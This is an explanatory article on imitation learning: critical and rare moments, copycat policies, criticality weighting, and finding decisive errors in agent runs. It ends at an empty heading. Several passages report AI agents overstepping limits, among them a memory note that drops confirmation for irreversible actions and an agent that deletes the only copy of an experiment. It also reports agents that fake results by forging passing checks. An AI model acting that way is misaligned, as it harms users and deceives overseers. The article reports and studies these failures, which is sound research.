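Behaviour cloning normally weights every recorded moment equally, although a few of them decide whether the task succeeds. Some of these moments are so rare that the recordings contain few or no examples of them. A policy can therefore match its teacher almost everywhere and still fail. The information a correction must add depends on why the policy missed a critical action.

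### Rare actions and critical actions

Rarity is how seldom an action comes up, while criticality is how much a small error in it can endanger the task. The mug robot's work has examples of all four combinations:

| | A small error does no harm | A small error can ruin the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Swinging the arm across an empty table | Lining up the gripper with the handle before a grasp |
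| **Rare** | Steering around a tea towel that someone left on the table | Tightening the grip when a wet mug starts to slip |

Common critical actions are easy to overlook because they look ordinary. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a small disturbance at each moment could raise the risk of failure. When a simulated robot picked up a hammer and drove in a nail, the estimate peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. The gripper hadn't touched anything yet, but a slight misalignment could make it drop the hammer. If the alignment was good, small errors in the grasp itself mattered less.

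Rarity is a better guide to what matters in driving than in the kitchen, because drivers seldom brake hard or swerve, and when they do, it is often to avoid a crash. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) used offline reinforcement learning to train simulated cars on over 100,000 recorded driving scenarios. When training drew on all moments equally, the cars collided in 16% of test scenarios, or 14% with some behaviour cloning added. When training favoured moments in which the human driver did something unusual, they collided in 6.5%. In the kitchen, the same rule could give the tea towel as much extra weight as the wet mug.

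### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a robot's task has 200 steps. The robot can recover from an error on 198 of them, but an error on either of the two decisive steps ruins the task.

| | Right on the 198 recoverable steps | Right on the 2 decisive steps | Average accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Policy B | 95% | 99% | 95% | 98% |

An engineer who chose by average accuracy would pick the policy that always fails.

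Training involves the same trade-off. A policy that gets one percentage point better on the recoverable steps gets 1.98 more steps right per run, the same gain as going from 0% to 99% on the two decisive steps. A large network with plenty of clean data can learn both, so averaging does the most harm when the network is small, the data are noisy or training is short.

Ciftci and colleagues found signs of this in a cube-stacking task, where an ordinary cloned policy tended to make larger errors in more critical states. Giving those states more weight helped in that task but not in a peg-insertion task, apparently because the policy there was already accurate at the critical moments and failed for other reasons.

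### How often a rare case turns up

Extra weight can't help if the decisive action isn't in the data. Suppose a mug slips once in every 500 runs. A set of 1,000 demonstrations then contains two slips on average, but the chance that it contains none is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{1000} \approx 13.5\%$$

There is a further 27% chance of exactly one slip, which is very little to learn from. A 95% chance of recording at least one slip requires about 1,500 demonstrations.

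Real tasks can go wrong in many ways. If there are 100 kinds of mishap, each as rare as the slip, the 1,000 demonstrations will miss 13 or 14 of them on average. In nearly 3% of its runs, the robot will then face a mishap it has no example of. Testing is also unlikely to reveal the problem, since a test with 50 mugs has a 90% chance of including no slip.

### Repeating the last action

Even when the recordings show the decisive action, a policy can score well without learning it. Most recorded actions resemble the one before, so repeating the last action is usually a good prediction.

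Wijmans, Datta and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception*. They trained simulated robots to move through scanned houses and answer questions, such as what colour the car in the garage was. The robots learned from recordings of the shortest routes, made up of forward steps, left turns, right turns and stops. A policy that always repeated the previous recorded action predicted these routes very accurately but missed every change of action.

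Their solution, inflection weighting, makes the changes count for more. If the data contain N steps, and the expert's action a_t differs from the previous one at n_I of them, each step gets the weight

$$w_t = \begin{cases} N/n_I & \text{if } a_t \neq a_{t-1} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss for a route is then the weighted average of the losses ℓ_t at its steps:

$$\ell_{\text{IW}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

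In their data, N/n_I was about 5.7, so the action changed at about 17.5% of steps. A policy that always repeated the last action would be right 82.5% of the time. With the weights, the steps where the action changes make up about 55% of the total weight, so the same policy would score only 45%.

Inflection weighting improved navigation for most of the models, especially those with a memory, which received the previous action as input. These models stopped closer to the object and had a better view of it, but they didn't answer the questions any better.

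The formula gives extra weight to any change of action, even though turning one step early is often harmless. It gives no extra weight to holding a mug steady over the edge of the shelf, which is critical, because the action stays the same. The formula also suits only separate actions such as "left" and "forward", since a robot arm's joint speeds change slightly at almost every step. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) instead defines a changepoint as a moment when a policy can't predict the expert's next action well from the expert's past actions alone.

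This definition helps explain why training can favour copying. In a simplified case, a policy that copies the last action is wrong only at changepoints. If changepoints make up 1% of the data, a policy that bases its actions on the scene must be right more than 99% of the time to have a lower error rate.

### Causal confusion

Copying the last action is one form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when it is on. Once the policy is driving, however, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so it can't prompt the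 policy to start braking. A policy trained on images without the dashboard has to learn when to brake from the road, and drives better.

De Haan and colleagues created the same problem in the video game Pong by printing the previous action in a corner of the screen. The policy given this extra information predicted unseen demonstrations better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in a driving game. Policies given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than policies without them, but drove little more than half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

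Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. A policy that copies the driver's last action predicts the driver's next action correctly throughout the recording, except when the light turns green and the driver switches from brake to throttle. If it controlled the car, it would never drive off. They expect this copycat problem when successive actions are similar and the policy can work out the last action from its inputs, for example by comparing two camera images.

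On all six simulated robots tested, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict from its own earlier actions than the expert's were from the expert's earlier actions. The greater the difference, the lower the policy's reward tended to be. Some clones of a running robot never started moving.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute these failures to covariate shift rather than confusion about causes. For example, a car that brakes by mistake receives its own braking as an input, which makes it brake again. The policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything relevant, so cloning would have found the right rule with unlimited data covering every situation.

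De Haan et al. and Spencer et al. agree that a signal can be reliable in the recordings and misleading once the policy is in control, but they propose different remedies. De Haan et al. try to identify the inputs that cause the expert's actions, by asking the expert or trying out different policies. Spencer et al. use a simulator to find out which states the policy reaches, and adjust the training accordingly.

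### Copying in recent policies

In 2025, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* still called the copycat problem a significant challenge for driving. One remedy it describes is to hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

For robot arms, the evidence is more mixed. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older policies, which predict a single best action, still relied too much on past actions. Diffusion policies had the opposite problem, with successive actions much less closely connected than the expert's. Training them to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones improved their performance. This training is almost the reverse of the usual fix for policies that copy past actions.

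Some of the remaining trouble with long histories may come from the network's design. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 policies and found that one common design often failed completely with long histories, while another worked well given enough demonstrations. They suspect that the first design explains some of the earlier pessimism about long histories, including Torne and colleagues'. They also note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

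Predicting many actions at once helps too. In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang et al., 2026), a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password while keeping track of how many buttons it had pressed. Policies that learned to predict the next 50 actions did much better than those that predicted only 10. One likely reason is that copying the last action is a poor way to predict a long sequence. If the action changes at 1% of steps, copying is right for the next step 99% of the time, but right for all of the next 50 only about 61% of the time.

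Sobol Mark and colleagues then trained the network to output the number of buttons pressed, the information it needed for the task. Its counts became more accurate on new expert runs but less accurate on its own runs, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The researchers conclude that the main problem is the limited range of histories in the data. A robot that has just fumbled a button has a history unlike any in the expert's recordings, so a cue that works on expert runs may not work on the robot's own.

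### Rescues that experts never show

More skilled demonstrators make this gap worse. Suppose a novice nearly drops one mug in 20 and an expert nearly drops one in 2,000, but both always catch it. In 1,000 demonstrations, the novice shows about 50 rescues, while there is a 61% chance that the expert shows none. However, the novice's ordinary movements are worse, so using less skilled demonstrators would not by itself solve the problem.

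Pomerleau described the problem in 1990 in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. His network learned to steer a van from examples of a person driving. Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the examples would never show how to get back there. Pomerleau's program therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were in the wrong place, and calculated the right steering for each. This worked because simple geometry gives the way back to the middle of a road, but there is no such formula for catching a slipping mug.

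Modern datasets also contain few recoveries. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. They argue that this lack helps explain why policies stop improving with more data. Even with over 5,000 demonstrations, the best specialised policies hung a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time. *Recova* (2026) likewise reports that most training data for robots that follow spoken or written instructions show successful runs from standard starting positions.

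Hu and colleagues had people take over when a robot seemed about to fail, move it back to a familiar position, and then complete that part of the task. Moving back doesn't advance the task, but it is often easier to learn than the task itself and lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always go back, it has a 94% chance of succeeding within three attempts. The resulting policies did better than the previous best with about a tenth of the data. However, this approach works only for errors the robot can undo, which excludes breaking a mug.

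Some apparent gaps in what a policy has learned close with more ordinary training. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, generated recoveries from the exact states in which its policy had failed. This raised the success rate for turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. But as the main training run continued, the original policy made up most of that difference without the recoveries.

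### Missing rescues and covariate shift

A rescue is missing if nobody has shown what to do in a state, however often the policy reaches it. This differs from covariate shift, which depends on how often the policy and the expert each reach a state.

For example, the mug robot's arm might be off course 10% of the time when it works alone, but only 1% of the time in the demonstrations. This mismatch is called covariate shift. The demonstrations still show how to get back on course, so an engineer can correct for the mismatch by counting those moments ten times in training. This doesn't work if the expert was never off course, because the demonstrations then contain no examples of getting back.

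This difference also determines whether the robot needs more help from the expert. Spencer and colleagues show that if the expert visits every state at least occasionally, existing demonstrations and a good simulator can be enough to stop errors from compounding. If the expert never visits some states and the robot's network can't copy the expert exactly, the robot may need new corrections.

Demonstrations can also lack a rescue without any covariate shift. Suppose someone bumps the table once in 500 runs, whether the expert or the robot is in control. If no bump happened during the demonstrations, the robot has no example of a rescue to follow.

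### Agents that rarely need to ask

Language-model agents have similar gaps in their training. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that an agent trained on an expert's actions never sees what happens after any other choice, which limits its ability to recover from errors. According to *PALADIN* (2025), training for agents that use software tools has usually ignored tool failures such as timeouts. *PALADIN* inserted failures into recorded runs and had a language model write the recoveries, producing more than 50,000 examples.

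Sometimes the critical action is to stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes requests for irreversible actions with serious consequences. An agent passes if it asks for confirmation, declines, or does only the safe part of the task. If a careful expert would ask before one command in 1,000, an agent that never asks will match the expert on 99.9% of commands. Training only on successful runs doesn't solve this, because a run in which the agent deleted the right folder without asking also counts as a success.

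*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined the servers that give agents access to outside tools. It estimates that 90% of destructive tools, such as those that can permanently delete data or move money, have no confirmation step on the server. If the program running the agent doesn't ask the user to confirm either, the agent's own question may be the only safeguard.

A reasonable correction can remove this safeguard. In a case from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete a file the user had added that morning. The agent asked for confirmation, and the user told it to go ahead without checking. The agent then saved a note for future sessions that the user preferred action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions".

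The test task was to remove an unreliable step from a storage system's setup. That step reapplied the system's access policy, so removing it could leave the storage less secure. Without the note's instruction not to ask, the agent asked first, and none of its ten runs was unsafe.

The user's correction made sense for a file they had just created, but the agent's note applied it to every command. A note limited to files the user had created that day would have kept the agent from repeating the question, and it would not have applied to the storage system.

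## How can the moments that most need correction be found?

A supervisor who can correct only some moments needs a way to rank them. Average accuracy doesn't show which few moments decide whether a task succeeds. Engineers can use a ranking to give stored demonstrations of high-ranking moments more weight in training, or to choose where to ask a person for new corrections. Researchers have tried several signals for ranking moments, and a badly chosen one can produce far worse results than using no signal at all.

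### Rare actions and disagreeing policies

Guillen-Perez's driving study, in which favouring unusual actions reduced collisions, tested rarity and two other signals. It measured rarity by sorting the drivers' recorded actions into a grid by acceleration and rate of turning. Moments in cells with fewer actions scored higher. This score takes little computation, but it misses critical actions that are common. It also ignores the surroundings, so braking hard for a plastic bag scores as high as braking equally hard for a child.

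To measure disagreement, Guillen-Perez trained five simple cloned policies, each on a different 80% of the data. The score of a state is the variance of their chosen accelerations plus the variance of their chosen rates of turning:

$$u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big(a_k^{\text{accel}}\big)+\mathrm{Var}_k\big(a_k^{\text{turn}}\big)$$

A high score suggests that the data don't settle what to do. But policies also disagree when there are two equally safe ways around an obstacle, which is harmless. They can also agree and all be wrong. If no recording shows a mug slipping, all five policies will probably carry on lifting as if nothing had happened. (A robot can use the same score to call for help during a run, with the same blind spot.)

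The remaining signal was a set of hand-written rules that raised the score for sudden changes of speed or direction, other vehicles on a converging path, closeness to the edge of the road, straying from the lane, and crowded scenes.

The study used each signal to give extra weight to single moments and, separately, to whole driving scenarios. Without any weighting, the cars collided in 14.0% of 1,000 test scenarios and succeeded in 64.5%.

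| Signal | Collisions (moments) | Collisions (scenarios) | Success (moments) | Success (scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 8.0% | 11.5% | 74.5% | 72.0% |
| Rarity of the action | 6.5% | 9.0% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Disagreement | 5.5% | 8.5% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

Chance could easily explain the one-point difference in collisions between disagreement and rarity. Weighting moments led to fewer collisions than weighting scenarios for all three signals, perhaps because weighting a scenario also gives extra weight to its uneventful seconds. Guillen-Perez concludes that weighting scenarios is better for long-range planning, but the figures clearly support this only for the hand-written rules, where the cars got 41 metres along their route with scenario weighting and 28 with moment weighting. With disagreement, they got slightly less far when scenarios were weighted.

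### How much the choice of action matters

Neither rarity nor disagreement measures consequences. To include them, let Q(s,a) be the chance of success if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. In 2018, Huang and colleagues proposed scoring a state by the gap between the best action and the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}Q(s,a)$$

where |A| is the number of available actions. In 2020, Karino and colleagues proposed the variance of Q over randomly chosen actions. Both scores are high when a random action would be much worse than a good one. A trained policy doesn't act at random, though. It makes small errors close to the right action, and these scores can rank moments wrongly for such a policy, as an invented example shows:

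| Action | Carrying the mug between two stacks of plates | Lining up with the handle |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's action | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slightly to the left | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Slightly to the right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Far to the left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Far to the right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gap between best and average | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Loss from the worst small error | 0 | 0.6 |

Between the plates, only a wild swing does damage. At the handle, a slight error to the left knocks the mug over, while a wild swing misses it and the robot can try again. The gap and the variance both rank the plates as more critical, even though a policy that makes small errors would do damage only at the handle. Both scores also require good estimates of Q for actions the robot would never take.

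### The worst small error

Ciftci and colleagues designed their measure, SCRIM (State CRIticality Measure), around small errors. It scores a state by how much worse the outcome could get if something changed the expert's action slightly, in the most harmful direction:

$$C_\epsilon(s)=\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon_j}\bar Q\big(s,\pi_E(s)+\delta\big)-\bar Q\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big)$$

Here π_E(s) is the expert's action, δ is the change to it, and ε_j is the largest change allowed in part j of the action, such as one direction of movement. Q̄ has the opposite sign from Q. A successful run counts as −1 and any other run as 0, so a higher value is worse. In the example, when the robot is at the handle, the expert's action has a value of −0.9 and the slight error to the left has a value of −0.3, so the criticality is 0.6.

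No one can try every possible δ in every state, so a second network learns to find harmful ones:

1. The researchers freeze the cloned policy, so that it no longer learns.
2. In practice runs, the second network (the adversary) adds a small change to each of the policy's actions, and the robot executes the sum.
3. A third network (the critic) learns from the outcomes to estimate Q̄.
4. Training moves the adversary towards changes that the critic rates as more likely to cause failure.
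5. The researchers then go through the demonstrations. At each moment, they compare the critic's value for the expert's action with its value after the adversary's change.

The score is better read as a ranking than as the literal added chance of failure from a single slip, because the critic learns from runs in which the adversary keeps interfering.

Training a network to make a policy fail at a task is often easier than training one to help it succeed, because there are more ways to fail than to succeed. Ciftci and colleagues compared their approach, SCRIM, with a network that learned helpful changes to the policy's actions. After 100,000 practice steps on cube stacking, a policy retrained with SCRIM's scores succeeded in 85% of runs, while the policy with helpful changes succeeded in none. On hammering, the policy with helpful changes did better, succeeding in 79% of runs compared with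 74% for SCRIM.

The engineer still has to choose ε, the maximum size of a change. If ε is too small, no change does harm, and if it is too large, every moment looks critical. In cube stacking, random changes up to the chosen size lowered the frozen policy's success rate from 72% to 24%, and changes four times as large lowered it to zero.

Ciftci and colleagues also derived an approximate bound on how much imitation errors cost. If J is a policy's expected result and γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which later results count for less, then

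$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon^2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[C_\epsilon(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\pi_E(s)\|^2\Big]$$

where the average runs over the states the expert visits. The square appears because the expert's action is assumed to be the best one nearby. Close to a peak the curve is nearly flat, so halving an error cuts its cost to about a quarter. Criticality measures how steeply the curve falls away from the peak. The bound suggests that behaviour cloning should multiply each squared error by the criticality of its state. It assumes an exact critic, so it motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works.

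### One hammer demonstration

In the recording of the simulated robot with the hammer, SCRIM's score rises during the reach, peaks as the gripper lines up with the handle, and then falls. The distance from the gripper to the hammer also marks the approach as important, but it stays the same once the robot is holding the hammer, so it can't distinguish between later moments. Another simple rule, which assumes that delicate work requires small movements, produces a spike at every change between phases of the task, risky or not. The gap and the variance have narrow peaks while the robot is in contact with something, but don't peak during the alignment.

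Ciftci and colleagues tested the score by using an adversary to interfere with the policy, since a peak in a plausible place doesn't prove that the score is right. The success rate fell by 20 percentage points when the adversary acted only at the 10% of hammering steps with the highest scores, but by 1 point when it acted at a random 10% of steps. Random changes of the same size at the high-scoring steps lowered the rate by only 3 points, so the danger at these moments comes from an error in one particular direction.

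The score also depends on a well-trained critic. With the adversary and critic from halfway through training, the test still worked for hammering, but on the other three tasks, choosing steps by score did no more damage than choosing them at random.

### What extra weight achieved

Ciftci and colleagues turned the scores into training weights by standardising them and weighting each moment in proportion to e^{z/T}, where z is the standardised score and T controls how strongly the weights favour critical moments. For cube stacking, T was about 2, so a moment two standard deviations above the average counted 2.8 times as much as an average one. They tuned every signal to spread its weight equally widely, so that the signals differed only in which moments they favoured. The table shows how often the retrained policies succeeded in 100 runs of each task.

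| Weighting | Stacking cubes | Turning a tap | Inserting a peg | Hammering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Closeness to the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Small movements | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% |
| Gap between best and average | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
| Variance | 77% | 45% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

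SCRIM's gains on stacking and hammering are too large to be luck, but its 8-point gain on the tap could be. Closeness to the object was the worst signal, though it seems a sensible guide to where care matters. Weighting by it made the robots almost useless, presumably because they hardly learned how to reach the object.

SCRIM's scores also helped to choose which data to keep. The average success rate was 47.0% with a random quarter of the demonstrated moments, only 1.5 points lower than with all of them, and 54.0% with a quarter chosen by SCRIM. On peg insertion, though, cutting the data to a quarter roughly halved the success rate, whether the quarter was random or chosen by SCRIM.

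On a real robot arm, the adversary needed only 50 practice runs for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Weighting raised the success rate from 56% to 76% for stacking and from 56% to 88% for hanging tape. Each rate comes from 25 runs, so the gain in stacking is five runs and could be chance. The gain in hanging tape is eight runs, which is less likely to be chance.

SCRIM's weights did not improve peg insertion, where the policy was already accurate at the critical moments. The method can make a robot copy its demonstrations more accurately at critical moments, but it can't teach it an action that no demonstration contains.

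### When old data are not enough

Suppose two of the mug robot's 1,000 demonstrations contain a slip, and each rescue lasts 20 steps. The rescues then make up 40 of the 200,000 steps in the data, or 0.02%. Counting each of those steps 50 times raises their share to about 1%, which may be enough to influence the policy. However, the robot still has only two rescues to learn from, and it may learn details specific to those two mugs.

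A score can still help find where a new correction is worth a person's time. The table is an inference from these results, and none of the papers tests it as a procedure.

| What the engineer finds | What is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy makes large errors at critical moments that the demonstrations cover | Accuracy | More weight on those moments |
| The policy copies a risky demonstration accurately | A safer way to do it | A new demonstration of that part |
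| The policy fails in states unlike any in the data | The right action | New corrections in those states |

Risky demonstrations are easy to mishandle. Ciftci and colleagues found that a high average score can indicate a demonstration that succeeded but nearly failed. In one such recording, the robot left a cube balanced on the edge of the cube below. SCRIM's weights would make the policy copy this placement more exactly, but a person should instead show the robot how to center the cube.

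The demonstrations' scores don't directly help with states outside the data, because SCRIM measures errors around the expert's action and those states have no expert action. The engineer has to run the policy, see where it fails, and work out which earlier moment needed a different action. Finding that moment has become a research problem of its own in work on language-model agents.

### Finding the wrong step in an agent's run

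A coding agent may take dozens of steps after its decisive error, so the step where a test fails is often not the one to correct. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) was an early test of whether a language model could find the decisive step, using logs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

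Later tests are larger, but accuracy is still low. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in failed runs. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution. The best of six large models found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of runs in which an agent operated a computer. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs, the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. A new way of organising the evidence raised accuracy on this collection from 13.2% to 24.1%.

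Training on labelled examples seems to help a model locate first mistakes more than size does. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, which did this better than much larger general models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, an agent's success rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. Both gains measure the benefit of choosing good attempts rather than correcting bad ones.

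All these scores measure agreement with human labels, but the labels may not mark the moments that matter. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked this by restarting failed coding runs from many intermediate steps to measure how the chance of success, V, changed over each run. This took about 331 restarts per run on average. The decisive step is the one where V drops most.

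Four OpenAI models then looked for the first mistake in 47 failed runs. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. Of the 95 different steps they marked, 64 had no drop. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator raised far fewer false alarms but was no better at finding drops. Of the 10 steps marked by the annotator that the researchers could check, 5 had no drop.

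The curves suggest why reading a transcript misleads. The largest drop usually came early, before the agent had edited anything, and in 81% of the decisive steps the agent only read something. In a variant of the web-shop example, the agent might open one file at step 9 and wrongly conclude that only the order page uses the date function. That conclusion would commit it to the edit at step 12, which is the step that looks like the mistake in the transcript.

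Many failed runs have no single decisive step. Shen and colleagues classed 30 of the 47 failures as gradual, meaning no one step accounted for half the loss. Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of failed runs. The method is also imprecise, even with hundreds of restarts. In simulated repeats, it picked the same step only 28% of the time.

A rough location can still be useful. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting a run once the agent's measured chance of success had fallen far enough would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the steps the models had marked lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points, partly because the models also interrupted runs that were going well.

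However, looking for drops in V can miss steps where a correction would help. V measures what this agent usually achieves from a given point. If the agent makes the same wrong edit every time, its chance of success is already close to zero before the edit, so V barely drops, even though a correction there could rescue every run. To find such a step, someone has to try a different action there.

### Correcting only the decisive step

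Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, tried different actions systematically. Their method, CSO, has five steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the researchers keep the failed runs.
2. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model suggests five other actions.
3. A scoring model rates them all from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the agent's own action scores low (below 0.45) and an alternative scores high (above 0.65).
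4. The system swaps in the alternative and lets the original agent finish the task.
5. If the agent now succeeds, training makes it prefer the alternative to its own action at that step.

The fourth step tests whether the agent can use the correction, which matters because even a clever move by an expert doesn't help an agent that can't follow it up.

The researchers trained an agent with 8 billion parameters and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The table shows its success rate on 103 of those questions. All the methods started from the same agent.

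| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.9% |
| Whole successful runs preferred to failed ones | 38.9% |
| Scores from the same scoring model at every step | 38.9% |
| Steps from successful runs preferred to steps from failed ones | 44.6% |
| CSO | 49.5% |

CSO got 11 more questions right than scoring every step did. On a harder set of 100 search tasks, it led by 29 points to 25. Preparing CSO's data took about 19% more tokens than scoring every step.

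Most of the benefit came from checking the outcome. Training with the check used 671 corrections and reached 49.5%, compared with 43.6% from 4,126 corrections without it. Checking every alternative, without the scoring model, reached 48.5% with 1,967 corrections. The harm from bad corrections therefore seems to outweigh the benefit of having more good ones.

The check can also give a wrong result by chance. If an agent has a 30% chance of success from some point whatever it does there, five attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time. Repeating the agent's own action as a control would reveal such cases. *DoVer* (2025) and *CausalFlow* (2026) also test suspected steps by changing them and continuing the run. *DoVer* could confirm or refute only 30–60% of its hypotheses.

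In another method, described in *SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the agent reviews its own runs, marks its errors and writes a short piece of advice for each. Training then applies the advice only at the marked steps. A small model trained this way succeeded in 98.4% of 128 household tasks in a text-based game, compared with 96.1% when it was trained with one piece of advice per run, applied at every step. The gap is three tasks, and the two versions differed in both how specific the advice was and where it applied. Removing an unrelated bonus for finishing quickly lowered the success rate more, by 5.4 percentage points.

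The paper has better evidence for applying advice only to the step it addresses. When a model received advice about one mistake, its probabilities also shifted elsewhere, and 57.9% of the measured shifts were at steps unrelated to the advice. Training on the whole run would have treated all of these shifts as corrections.

Some of the gains from sparse correction may not come from good targeting. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model correct students' solutions to mathematics problems at a single token per solution. Correcting the token where teacher and student differed most usually worked at least as well as correcting every token, but correcting a randomly chosen token also improved the students substantially. The main comparisons for CSO and SCOPE don't include a version that corrects the same number of random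 steps, so we can't tell the benefit of correcting the right steps from that of correcting fewer.

In all these experiments, a model wrote the corrections. CSO needs an alternative action before it can test a step, so a programmer working alone would write many corrections that the test would reject. It would make more sense to let a strong model find the steps where some alternative works, and then ask the programmer about those steps.

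### Failures that nobody has recorded

Each method that uses outcomes misses any harm that its definition of failure doesn't cover. CSO examines only failed runs, and SCRIM counts a run as a success if the robot stacks the cubes but scratches the table. Rahman and colleagues also checked successful runs and found that some agents had done serious damage in them. One had deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free up disk space. Of the 65 unsafe actions they found across all runs, 75% were irreversible, and a search for suspicious commands missed 77% of them.

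SCRIM's adversary can also find only failures that can happen in its practice runs. If the simulator has no wet mugs, no change to the robot's action will make one slip. The scores also apply to one frozen policy, so they may become outdated if retraining changes its weak points.

A detector trained on labelled mistakes may generalise to some extent. Scout was trained on coding and computer-use runs but could also locate mistakes in scientific data analysis, though these may not have been new kinds of mistake. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes how to test whether a weakness is general by building new tasks that keep the suspected cause of a failure and change everything else. Someone must already suspect a cause before using this method.

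Rahman and colleagues also examined the mistakes that fitted none of the 88 kinds on their prepared list. This led them to an unexpected group of agents that faked their results, for example by forging a passing check.

A supervisor can do something similar by spending part of the available time on randomly chosen runs, regardless of score. If a new fault affects 1% of runs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected run. The supervisor would have to read each run in full, because the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

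## Who should decide when a correction is given?

A supervisor can give corrections on a schedule, such as by reviewing a random sample of runs, watch and step in whenever it seems necessary, or wait for the learner to ask. A schedule requires no judgement, but most of its corrections fall on moments that didn't need one. To step in, the supervisor must be watching and recognise the error in time. Waiting for requests works only if the learner can tell when it needs help.

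### Letting people choose their own feedback

In experiments on self-controlled feedback, learners decide when to get feedback. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first, in which Janelle and colleagues (1997) had 48 people throw tennis balls at a target with their non-dominant hand. Twelve could ask for knowledge of performance (KP) whenever they liked. When they asked, the experimenter showed them a video of the throw, pointed out its most serious fault and explained how to fix it. Another twelve, the yoked learners, had no choice and each got feedback after the same throws as a partner in the first group. The rest got either a summary of their technique after every five throws or only knowledge of results (KR). In a test more than two days later, the people who had chosen when to get feedback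 threw more accurately and with better form than any other group.

Yoking keeps the amount and timing of the feedback equal. What differs is the act of choosing, and how well the feedback fits the learner's own attempts. (The design can't show whether people choose a sensible amount, because their partners get the same amount.)

The motivational explanation, part of Wulf and Lewthwaite's OPTIMAL theory, is that choosing makes people feel in control, so they expect to do well and try harder. If so, even an irrelevant choice should help. Some experiments reported better learning when people chose the colour of their golf balls or a picture to hang in the laboratory.

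The informational explanation is that people ask when an answer would be useful. Chiviacowsky and Wulf (2002), who tested 30 adults, argued that choosing lets learners fit practice to their needs. In a 2014 experiment by Carter and colleagues, people learned more than their yoked partners if they could decide after an attempt whether to hear the result, but not if they had to decide beforehand. Learners also tend to ask after attempts they think went well. Williams, Tseung and Carnahan (2017), in *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning*, point out that this fits both explanations, since hearing that an attempt went well is encouraging and also shows which movement to repeat.

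### What was left after correcting for bias

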